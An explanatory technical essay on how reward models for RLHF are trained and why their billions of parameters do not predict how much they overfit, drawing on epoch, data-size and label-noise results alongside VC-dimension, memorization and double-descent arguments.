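# The low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning and why parameter counts mislead about reward-model overfitting

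## Reward models, comparisons and the puzzle of their size

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two responses people prefer. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, which should be higher for the response a person would choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second language model (the policy) writes hundreds of thousands of responses while it learns. That is too many for people to judge, so the reward model scores them instead. The policy learns from these scores, including any that are wrong.

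Reward models mostly generalize to new comparisons, even though they have several billion parameters and are trained on only tens of thousands of human judgments. An old rule of thumb in statistics implies that such a model should memorize its training data and predict nothing else. One explanation for the discrepancy is that fine-tuning a pretrained model uses only a few of the directions in which its weights could move, so the parameter count greatly overstates how many quantities the data must determine.

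### How developers build one

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds to compute that prediction. Pretraining sets these weights using a very large body of text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) made reward models for summaries of Reddit posts from language models pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

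A language model represents each token as a hidden vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates using the text so far. The final hidden vector at the last token of a response can carry information about the whole prompt and response. An ordinary language model passes this vector to an output layer that produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear head, which has one weight for each entry of the vector. The head multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products to get the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this design, which is still the default, to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

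In the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues, the hidden vector has 4,096 entries, so the head has only about 4,096 weights. These weights start at random values, so the first scores are meaningless. All the other weights come from earlier training on text.

The model is then trained by gradient descent. For a small batch of comparisons, the training program computes how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss (a number that measures how bad the predictions are). It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, including the pretrained weights and those in the head. The update is the difference between the final weights and the pretrained weights. With 64 comparisons to a batch, one pass through the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues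 collected takes only about a thousand steps.

### From two scores to a loss

One comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a person preferred. To learn from it, the model needs a way to turn two scores into a probability. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score r, this becomes

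P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss on a comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the person actually preferred:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model gives A a 77% chance of being preferred. If the labeler preferred A, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the labeler preferred B, which the model gave only a 23% chance, the loss is about 1.46. The gradient on the weights is also larger in the second case, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability the model gave to the response the labeler rejected. That probability is 0.23 if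 the labeler chose A and 0.77 if the labeler chose B.

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 give the same probability, and the same loss, as scores of 1.5 and 0.3. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and recommends judging the model by its accuracy and calibration on new pairs rather than treating the raw score as a measure of worth.

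### What it means to overfit

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response has the higher score. Random guessing gives about 50%. Log loss is the average of the loss above, and a model that gives both responses in every pair the same score has a log loss of log 2, about 0.69. Training accuracy and training log loss are measured on the comparisons the model learned from, while test accuracy and test log loss are measured on new comparisons from the same source.

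The generalization gap is performance on the training comparisons minus performance on new ones. For log loss, where lower is better, it is test loss minus training loss. A model overfits when further fitting to the training comparisons makes its predictions on new ones worse. If training accuracy rises from 70% to 80% while test accuracy rises from 69% to 72%, the gap grows from one percentage point to eight, but the model has not overfitted, because its predictions on new comparisons improved.

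Noise in the labels is a reason to expect reward models to overfit. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labelers who saw the same comparison agreed 72% of the time. If each label is an independent draw from one pool of opinion, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match only between 72% and 83% of single labels. The figure is 72% if some comparisons are unanimous and all the rest are coin flips, and 83% if every comparison is equally contentious. A reward model with a training accuracy of 95% on such data would have memorized labels that depended on who happened to label each comparison, which would not help it predict labels for new comparisons.

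Accuracy and log loss can also diverge, which causes much of the confusion about whether reward models overfit. Suppose a model ranks 70% of new comparisons correctly and, for simplicity, that its two scores always differ by the same amount, the margin. If further training stretches all the scores without changing any ranking, the margin grows and the log loss can change, but accuracy stays at 70%.

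| Margin between the two scores | Probability given to the favorite | Test accuracy | Test log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 0.95 |

At a margin of 1, the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. At a margin of 2, it still picks the right response seven times in ten, but its log loss is worse than that of a model that gives both responses in every pair the same score. Gradient descent tends to stretch margins in this way because, once the model ranks all the training comparisons correctly, doubling every score always lowers the training loss, and no finite margin minimizes it.

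Whether stretching the scores does harm depends on how they are used. Someone who generates sixteen responses and keeps the one with the highest score needs only the ranking. Reinforcement learning uses the score itself, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. Tripling the scores weakens that penalty as much as dividing it by three would.

Lambert describes training reward models for one epoch, a single full pass through the training data, as the most common practice today. Ziegler and colleagues said they stopped there to avoid overfitting a small set of human labels. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models of their own on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and found that eight of the eighteen best models they listed had trained for two epochs. They measured accuracy, whereas warnings against a second epoch often rest on log loss, and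 the table shows how both findings could be right.

### Six billion parameters and 33,207 prompts

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, the reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. The reward model has 6 billion parameters, and its training set has 33,207 prompts, of which labelers wrote 6,623 and customers wrote 26,584. It therefore has about 180,000 parameters per prompt.

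The ratio is lower when counted per comparison instead of per prompt. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the whole set holds somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the team dropped. That gives between 5,000 and 30,000 parameters per comparison. But counting every pair overstates the evidence, because the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. If A beat B and B beat C, then A must also rank above C, so that third pair adds no information. A fair count of independent evidence lies somewhere between the number of prompts and the number of pairs.

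This complication doesn't arise in the summarization data, because labelers judged two summaries at a time. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters has about 103,000 parameters for each of the 64,832 comparisons.

Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, and the larger ones usually generalize better, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Even the smallest have far more parameters than there are comparisons in training sets like these.

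A reward model with far more parameters than comparisons breaks the rule "no more parameters than data points", which has sound reasoning behind it. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different x-values, even random ones, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict an eleventh. Similarly, each comparison only requires a reward model to make one score difference positive. If the score is a weighted sum of features, with at least as many weights as comparisons, then (barring coincidences among the features) some choice of weights gives 100% training accuracy, even on random labels. With thousands of weights per comparison, the data leave almost every direction in parameter space undetermined. By this rule, we should expect a perfect score on the training set and close to chance accuracy on new comparisons.

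The evidence points against the parameter-count argument's other prediction, that a larger model will do worse on the same data. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and found that doubling the model size raised accuracy on validation comparisons by about 1.8%, while doubling the data raised it by 1.1%. Ouyang and colleagues settled on 6 billion parameters because their 175-billion-parameter reward models were unstable in training and took a lot of compute to run. They did not cite overfitting, and they noted that the larger models could reach a lower validation loss. Larger models are usually also better pretrained, which is how Malik and colleagues explain the same trend on their benchmark. These results therefore don't show that extra parameters help by themselves, only that any harm they did was smaller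 than the benefit that came with them.

If the developers had frozen the 6.7-billion-parameter network and trained only its head, the comparisons would have had to determine about 4,096 numbers, with nearly sixteen comparisons for each, and the rule would have given no reason to expect overfitting. The network would have been just as large, so the size of the model cannot be the right thing to weigh against the amount of data. The data should be weighed against how much of the model the comparisons have to determine, which in full fine-tuning is, at least on paper, all of it.

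### The proposed answer

The explanation examined here is that a pretrained model already represents so much of what matters to people's preferences that adjusting it along only a few directions in parameter space is enough to produce a good reward model. The second part of the explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning finds a solution about that simple, even though it can move in billions of directions.

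Evidence for one of these claims is not automatically evidence for the other. The first is that a simple solution exists. Researchers can test it by choosing a small number of directions before training, letting the weights move only along those, and measuring how much performance is lost. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of directions that keeps most of the performance. The second claim is about which solution gradient descent finds when the weights can move in any direction. A simple solution can exist among many complicated ones that fit the training comparisons equally well, so its existence doesn't determine which one training will reach.

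A low dimension can explain good predictions on new data only if it is low relative to the number of comparisons, rather than the number of parameters. Suppose again that the score is a weighted sum of features. Every gradient step is then a combination of the feature differences in the comparisons, so after training on 64,832 comparisons the update lies in a space of at most 64,832 dimensions, even if the model has billions of weights. That is a tiny fraction of the parameter space, but it doesn't explain good predictions on new data, because 64,832 dimensions are enough to fit 64,832 arbitrary labels.

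If only the first claim is true, an engineer could still limit overfitting by restricting training to a few directions chosen in advance. But the reward models in the figures above came from full fine-tuning, which has no such restriction, so their good results would need another explanation.

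## How much reward models overfit in practice

OpenAI's early reward models predicted new human judgments nearly as well as a second labeler would have, which they could not have done if they had mostly memorized their training data. Results from longer training are less consistent. Log loss on new comparisons often starts to rise within an epoch or two. Accuracy often holds steady, though one company has reported a collapse.

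All of these measurements use new comparisons. Developers rarely publish how well a reward model does on the comparisons it learned from, so the size of the generalization gap is less certain than most discussions suggest. Most of the evidence comes from how performance on new comparisons changes when developers add data, repeat it or change the model's size.

### Data and model size

The seven models Stiennon and colleagues tested span a little over six doublings in size, which at 1.8 points of validation accuracy per doubling comes to a gain of about 11 points. Their training sets span three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, which at 1.1 points per doubling comes to about 3 points.

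The gain from more data is a better guide to overfitting than the gain from a larger model, because a larger model usually also has better pretraining. A reward model that has fitted the quirks of 8,000 labels should improve when it gets eight times as many, since the quirks tend to cancel out in a larger sample. The 3-point gain is therefore a rough measure of the accuracy lost by using the small sample. It may overstate the harm from overfitting, because the extra comparisons also cover topics and mistakes that were missing from the first 8,000. But accuracy was still rising at 64,000 comparisons, so the full loss from limited data was more than 3 points.

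Stiennon and colleagues trained their models only on Reddit posts but also tested them on summaries of news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of the news comparisons and the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 62.4%, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. In another test, the larger model preferred summaries that labelers had improved with small edits over the originals 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred them. Memorizing particular Reddit summaries would help little on either test.

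Ouyang and colleagues came closest to publishing both a training figure and a test figure. They split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the judgments of four and tested them on the fifth, rotating the test group and repeating the process with three random seeds. Accuracy averaged 69.6% on the held-out labelers and 72.4% on labelers in the training groups.

This difference of 2.8 points is hard to interpret because Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether the 72.4% was measured on comparisons the models had already seen. If it was, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points when both the comparisons and the labelers were new, so the generalization gap in accuracy was very small. If the labelers were familiar but the comparisons were new, the 2.8 points only measure how much people differ from one another, and accuracy on the training comparisons could have been far higher than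 72.4%.

On either reading, the reward models predicted labels about as well as people did. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, almost exactly the models' accuracy on familiar labelers. By the reasoning used earlier for the summarization data, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match between 73% and 84% of single labels here, so the models may have been anywhere from close to the best possible accuracy to 11 points below it.

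### Many comparisons from one ranking

For InstructGPT, each ranking of up to nine responses yielded as many as 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled the comparisons from all the prompts into one dataset, which caused the reward model to overfit within a single epoch.

Their explanation is that one pass over the comparisons amounts to several passes over the responses. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons, and shuffling scatters those eight across the epoch. By the sixth comparison, training has already updated the model's weights five times on the same response.

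Suppose a labeler ranks a good response last by mistake. The response then loses all eight comparisons, and each one pushes the model to lower that response's score further. The model can fit these comparisons by learning to recognize something peculiar to that response, such as an unusual name, which won't help it judge any other response.

Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch. The model scores each of the nine responses once instead of up to eight times, which takes less compute. The training program then averages the loss over the 36 comparisons, so the whole ranking contributes to a single change in the weights. A mistaken ranking still moves the weights in the wrong direction, but only once. Averaging also gives a prompt with nine responses no more influence than a prompt with four, even though nine responses yield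 six times as many comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues report that validation accuracy and log loss were both much better without shuffling, though they give no figures. Overconfidence alone would have left accuracy unchanged, so the shuffled data must also have led the model to rank some new pairs wrongly.

This result is hard to explain by parameter count, because the overfitting went away without any change to the number of parameters or the human judgments. Repetition may not have been the only cause, though. Grouping comparisons by prompt can also mean fewer and larger steps, which might account for part of the improvement.

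### Second and later epochs

Ouyang and colleagues trained their final reward model for one epoch because further epochs quickly made its validation loss worse. Training was much less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and changing it by as much as 50% gave similar results. A higher learning rate generally moves the weights further from where they started, so this is weak evidence that repeating the same comparisons did more harm than moving the weights further. The loss that got worse was log loss, and they mention no matching fall in accuracy.

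The same team had a good reason not to rely on validation loss alone. Before any reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on example responses written by labelers. Its validation loss also rose after one epoch, but they trained it for 16 epochs because further training kept improving its reward-model scores and its ratings from people. This result is for a policy, not a reward model, but it shows that log loss can rise while performance improves on the task people care about.

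Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, tested repeated epochs under more controlled conditions. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on HH, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They replaced the human labels with labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model already trained on the same dataset, sampling each label with the probability implied by that model's scores. The labels were therefore noisy, like human labels, but Zhu and colleagues knew the true scores behind them.

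Test log loss began to rise after one or two epochs, although the largest model had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest. If parameter counts governed overfitting, we might expect it to have started at very different times. On HH, test accuracy also fell. It did not fall significantly when Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. Overconfidence alone could explain a rise in log loss on the summaries, but not the fall in accuracy on HH, where the models must have started to misjudge test comparisons that they had earlier judged correctly.

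Zhu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to responses that appear in very few comparisons, where one unlucky label can drive a score toward infinity. Their remedy is to soften the labels after each epoch, replacing each one with 30% of the old label plus 70% of the model's predicted probability. If the old label is 1 and the model gives the winner a probability of 0.8, the new label is 0.86. If the model gives the winner only 0.3, the new label is 0.51, which trains the model to score the two responses almost equally.

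With softened labels, test loss kept falling until training converged. At the end of each epoch, the procedure also went back to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the best validation loss. This may partly explain the result, since it would help keep test loss from rising whatever the labels were. Still, the result suggests that repeated passes are harmful mostly because they train the model to fit every label exactly, including the wrong ones.

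Accuracy can hold steady for many more epochs than log loss can. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of why reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to produce longer responses, trained reward models on three datasets of 18,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers normally stopped training when accuracy on the evaluation set stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. For one analysis they trained for five epochs, and accuracy still had not dropped significantly. They didn't report log loss for these runs, and it could have risen a good deal.

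*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, states that reward models tend to memorize heavily and that their performance collapses in a second epoch over the same data. It calls the collapse catastrophic but gives no figures and doesn't specify whether it means accuracy or log loss, so the result is hard to compare with those from elsewhere, where five epochs did little harm.

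Cohere's solution was to train in two stages on different data. The first stage ran for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples that an ensemble of reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality samples and a peak learning rate less than a tenth as high. For the most trusted comparisons, Cohere set the target probability to 0.999 instead of 1. The loss is then smallest when the two scores differ by about 6.9, so training no longer pushes them apart without limit, although the model can still memorize which response won.

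Malik, Pyatkin and their coauthors reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. In controlled experiments with their own reward models, they found that training for more than one epoch can help, contrary to the usual advice. But they tested the models on RewardBench 2, which doesn't come from the same source as the training comparisons. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. A second epoch could fit the training labels too closely and still improve results on such a test, for instance if the model was still getting better at telling correct mathematics from incorrect.

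Low scores on RewardBench 2 aren't evidence of overfitting either. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, but they have to pick the correct response from four instead of two. If a model ranks the correct response above any particular wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the correct response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time. The change of format could therefore account for most of the 20-point drop, and the questions are also harder.

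Other teams choose the number of epochs to suit the size of the dataset. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduced a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs for training reward models. As a baseline, it trained a 70-billion-parameter model for one epoch on each of two other datasets and for two epochs on HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, to make up for its smaller size. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) also used two epochs to train models with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters on the Skywork collection of preference data. Two epochs is evidently an ordinary choice, but we can't tell from these choices how much accuracy the second epoch gained or lost.

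HelpSteer2 is an extreme case of many parameters and little data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on its 10,000 pairs has about 7 million parameters per pair. Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 nevertheless had state-of-the-art accuracy on the original RewardBench when the dataset came out. These models predict five ratings of each response, so a pair gives them more information than a single preference label would, but still far less than 7 million numbers' worth.

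### Training on a tenth of the data

Newer results suggest that having too few comparisons can reduce accuracy more than it did in OpenAI's summarization experiments. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used a strong reward model to evaluate responses and a weaker one to represent developers who have little data. They set aside 10% of each dataset for testing, trained the strong model on the rest, and trained the weak one on a tenth of the strong model's data. They fully fine-tuned both for two epochs with the same settings. The table gives each model's accuracy on the test comparisons. The last column gives the gain per doubling of data, which is the total gain divided by 3.3, the number of doublings in a tenfold increase.

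| Dataset | Trained on a tenth | Trained on all | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 69.5% | 76.2% | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Argilla | 82.5% | 92.3% | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 77.9% | 85.6% | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| HH | 62.4% | 70.2% | 7.8 | 2.3 |

These gains per doubling are two to three times the 1.1 points in the summarization experiments. A loss of 7 to 10 points is serious for a reward model. Overfitting may cause some of it, since a second pass over a small dataset can lead the model to memorize more of the labels.

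With the number of epochs and the batch size held fixed, however, a model trained on a tenth of the data also gets a tenth of the training steps. The weaker models may therefore have stopped training before they had learned all they could from their data, which is the opposite of overfitting. Researchers could test this by training them for more epochs and measuring their test accuracy. It would rise if the models had been undertrained and fall if more passes over so little data did harm.

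Differences in test accuracy between datasets also don't measure overfitting. On Nectar, another preference dataset, a reward model trained on a tenth of the data reached 93.0%, while on HH a model trained on all of the data reached only 70.2%. This doesn't necessarily mean the HH model overfitted more. HH may contain more pairs of responses that are close in quality, or less consistent labels, in which case no amount of data would bring the model to 93%. Measuring overfitting requires comparing a model's test accuracy with its own training accuracy, or with its test accuracy earlier in training.

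### The missing training accuracies

Researchers usually define a reward model's generalization as its accuracy on unseen comparisons, regardless of its training accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this definition, with ties counting as half, and cites five other papers that use it. By this definition, a reward model with 70% accuracy on new comparisons generalizes equally well whether its training accuracy is 71% or 99%. That makes sense for a developer who wants to choose the best model, but it also means that papers rarely report the training accuracy needed to calculate a generalization gap.

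The next table lists the results and shows which ones concern log loss. Only one of the results includes a figure that might be a training accuracy.

| Source | What changed | Measure | Effect on new comparisons | Training figure given with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | New labelers | Accuracy | 69.6% | 72.4%, possibly on unseen comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Comparisons shuffled, one epoch | Accuracy and log loss | Both much worse | None |
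| Ouyang and colleagues | Several epochs | Log loss | Worse | None |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Eight times the data | Accuracy | About 3 points better | None |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Ten times the data | Accuracy | 7 to 10 points better | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Repeated epochs on HH | Accuracy and log loss | Both worse | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Repeated epochs on Reddit summaries | Accuracy | No significant fall | None |
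| *A Long Way to Go* | Five epochs | Accuracy | No significant fall | None |
| *Command A* | Second epoch | Not specified | Collapse | None |
| Malik and colleagues | More than one epoch | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Sometimes better | None |

A few extra epochs had a modest effect on accuracy in several of these studies, though not on HH and certainly not at Cohere. But log loss can get worse quickly enough that developers stop after one epoch. The generalization gap after one epoch is plausibly modest, but this is mostly untested. Good accuracy on new comparisons doesn't show that the gap is small, because training accuracy could still be much higher.

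The missing training accuracy matters for the low-dimensional explanation. Two reward models could both predict 72% of new labels correctly even if one had a training accuracy of 75% and the other 95%. The first would have learned little that applies only to its training comparisons, while the second would have memorized many noisy labels without much damage to its other predictions. If fine-tuning changed a model along far fewer directions than there were training comparisons, the model should resemble the first, because it would have difficulty fitting so many arbitrary labels. The second would need a different explanation for why memorization did so little harm.

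Developers could find out which kind they have, using very little compute, by scoring a few thousand of the training comparisons again after training. The accuracy normally recorded during the first epoch can't replace this check, because the model scores each batch before it learns from it. In a single pass without repeated responses, that record is a test accuracy averaged over all the earlier, less trained versions of the model.

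## Why a parameter count does not measure the capacity to overfit

The number of parameters predicts the generalization gap accurately for some models, but for others its prediction can be too small or too large. A model with two parameters can overfit a thousand comparisons, and a network with over a million can memorize its training data and still predict well. The number of directions in parameter space that the data determine is usually more informative, although it also has problems.

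### Where the rule works

Ordinary linear regression sets its coefficients to fit the training data as closely as possible, so each one fits some of the noise. With p coefficients, n data points and noise of variance σ², the fitted values have an average variance of σ²p/n. Fitting ten coefficients to 100 points therefore gives fitted values with an average variance one tenth that of the noise. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) explains that statisticians calibrate other measures of complexity to match the parameter count for ordinary linear regression.

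Akaike's information criterion, a standard formula from 1974, extends the idea to log loss. If the model is roughly correct and there is plenty of data, test log loss exceeds training log loss by about p/n. For a reward model with only its 4,096-weight head trained on 64,832 comparisons, the predicted gap is about 0.06. Using all 6.7 billion weights gives a gap of about 103,000, which is absurd because a model that gives every pair even odds has a log loss of only 0.69. The formula assumes that the data determine every parameter, so it doesn't apply when all the weights are counted.

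For classifiers, the classical measure of capacity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three points in all eight ways if the points don't lie on one line, but they can't separate any four points in all sixteen ways. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, which is also the number of parameters that define such a classifier.

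According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), if a class of models has a finite VC dimension, then with enough data every model in the class will probably have nearly the same error on new examples as on the training examples, whatever the source of the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no amount of data gives that guarantee.

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its parameter count. For networks of piecewise linear units with W parameters and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) places it between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. Bartlett wrote in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998) that earlier results of this kind suggested the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the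 number of parameters, which matches the old rule of thumb.

But the theorem covers the worst case. It must hold for every data source, including one with random labels, and for any model in the class that training might produce. With thousands of parameters per comparison, the bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing better than guessing, so the gap could be large or small.

The theorem also concerns the range of models that a developer can choose between using the data, and those models can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose a developer has ten finished reward models with 6.7 billion parameters each, and uses 64,832 independent comparisons only to pick the best one. A standard calculation gives a 95% chance that all ten have a training accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of their test accuracy. The calculation doesn't involve the parameter count, because the developer used the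 comparisons only to choose among ten models.

### One parameter that can fit any labels

A parameter count can also greatly understate a model's capacity to overfit. For example, a classifier that labels a number x positive if sin(αx) is positive, and negative otherwise, has only one parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite. Sterkenburg and colleagues take this example from Vapnik.

Suppose the training points are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with the labels negative, positive and negative. Setting α to 1011π fits all three, because the sines of 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π have those signs. In this construction, the number multiplying π always ends in 1, and each earlier digit stores a label, with 1 for negative and 0 for positive. A number with 1,001 digits could store a thousand coin flips in the same way, but it wouldn't help predict the next one.

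*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) takes this further with a smooth function of one parameter that can reproduce any dataset, including images and sound, to any precision. These functions are contrived, and gradient descent would struggle to find the right α because a tiny relative change in α flips many labels. But overfitting with few parameters doesn't require such functions.

### Two adjustable numbers and 1,001 comparisons

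Zhu and colleagues apply the ordinary reward-model loss to an example bandit problem, a standard simplification in which a learner chooses from a fixed list of options and receives a reward. The three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, so under the Bradley-Terry model option 1 has a 73% chance of beating either of the others. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once.

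Since only differences between scores matter, the learner fits two numbers, with about 500 comparisons for each. By the old rule, it should not overfit.

The first number is easy to estimate. Option 1 beats option 2 in about 731 of 1,000 comparisons, and the loss is lowest when the model predicts that same frequency, which requires a score difference of about 1. Chance typically moves this estimate by only 0.07.

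The second difference depends on a single label. If option 1 won, the loss on that comparison is 0.31 at a difference of 1, 0.05 at a difference of 3 and 0.00005 at a difference of 10. The loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so the best fit is a difference of plus infinity. There is a 27% chance that option 3 won instead, and then the best fit is minus infinity. In that case the model ranks option 3 first, and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring option earns 0 instead of 1.

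New comparisons from the same source would hardly reveal the mistake, because only about one in 1,001 involves option 3. Test accuracy falls by about 0.05 percentage points, and average test log loss rises by 0.1 only once the difference has reached about 138 in the wrong direction. But if training continues to the best fit, the log loss can grow without limit. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons there is a three-option problem where this happens with a probability of at least 9%. This is lower than 27% because the number of comparisons with option 3 is random in the proof, and it is exactly one only about 37% of the time.

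Overfitting also depends on how long training lasts, even when the number of parameters stays the same. If all scores start equal, the first gradient step changes each score in proportion to that option's wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, these differences are about +461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and +1 for option 3. After this step, the model still ranks option 1 first, although it wrongly puts option 2 far below option 3. The single unlucky label outweighs the evidence for option 1 only after further training.

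A real reward model computes every score from shared weights, so comparisons of other responses help limit the damage from one bad label. The bandit is most like a reward model when a response has a feature that appears in only one or two comparisons.

### Networks that memorize noise and still generalize

The best-known evidence that large networks can generalize despite their capacity comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

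The table gives their results without regularization (techniques such as penalizing large weights). Every network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels and at least 99.3% on the random ones. Guessing would give a test accuracy of 10%.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Accuracy gap in points, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 14 | 9.8% |
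| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 24 | 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 48 | 10.5% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 49 | 10.6% |

Changing the labels raised the Inception network's generalization gap from 14 points to 90, while the network's parameter count stayed the same. A measure of capacity that depends only on the network and the images would be the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Parameter count also doesn't rank the four networks correctly by generalization gap, since the smallest network has the largest gap on the true labels.

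Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that training can reach more than a small, simple part of what a network could represent, because the same training procedure found weights that fit random labels. They conclude that this rules out one possible defense of the classical theory. Fitting arbitrary labels also takes few parameters. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each, using 2n + d parameters, or about 103,000 for CIFAR-10.

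We can't apply this result directly to reward models, because preference labels are much noisier than photograph labels. In the summarization data, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match at most 83% of individual labels. A reward model with 100% training accuracy on such data would therefore have a generalization gap of at least 17 points, however well it had learned people's preferences. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue more generally that a model can memorize noisy labels and still have good test accuracy, but not a small generalization gap. If reward models have a small gap after one epoch, they can't have memorized most of the noise, even though much smaller networks can do so when trained from scratch for many epochs.

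### Small weights and double descent

Bartlett (1996) found that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. He considered networks with l layers of sigmoid units, in which the magnitudes of the weights into each unit sum to at most A. If such a network fits m training examples well, its probability of misclassifying a new one exceeds an estimate based on the training error by a margin that grows with (cA)^(l(l+1)/2), where c is a constant, and shrinks with the square root of m.

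This bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, except through logarithmic factors that Bartlett leaves out. A network can be very wide as long as its weights are small, because small weights prevent its output from changing sharply between similar inputs. With two layers, doubling A makes the margin eight times as large, so compensating takes 64 times as much data. With many layers, the exponent on A becomes enormous, so the bound isn't a practical explanation for a modern language model. Zhang and colleagues add that it doesn't cover networks of rectified linear units, which are now common. The bound still shows that a guarantee need not depend on the parameter count.

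Small weights also help explain double descent, the pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. Test error usually peaks where the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it to at least 1989.

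A linear model with one training example shows why test error can fall again. Suppose the example has a target of 1 and a single feature equal to 0.1, so the weight must be 10 to fit it. For a new example whose feature is 0.5, any error in the training target becomes five times as large in the prediction.

If both examples also have a second feature, equal to 1, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the training example. The smallest pair is about 0.10 and 0.99. With this solution, an error in the training target changes the new prediction by about the same amount, so the extra parameter has made the model less sensitive to noise. For linear models, gradient descent finds the solution closest to its starting weights, which is the smallest solution when it starts from zero.

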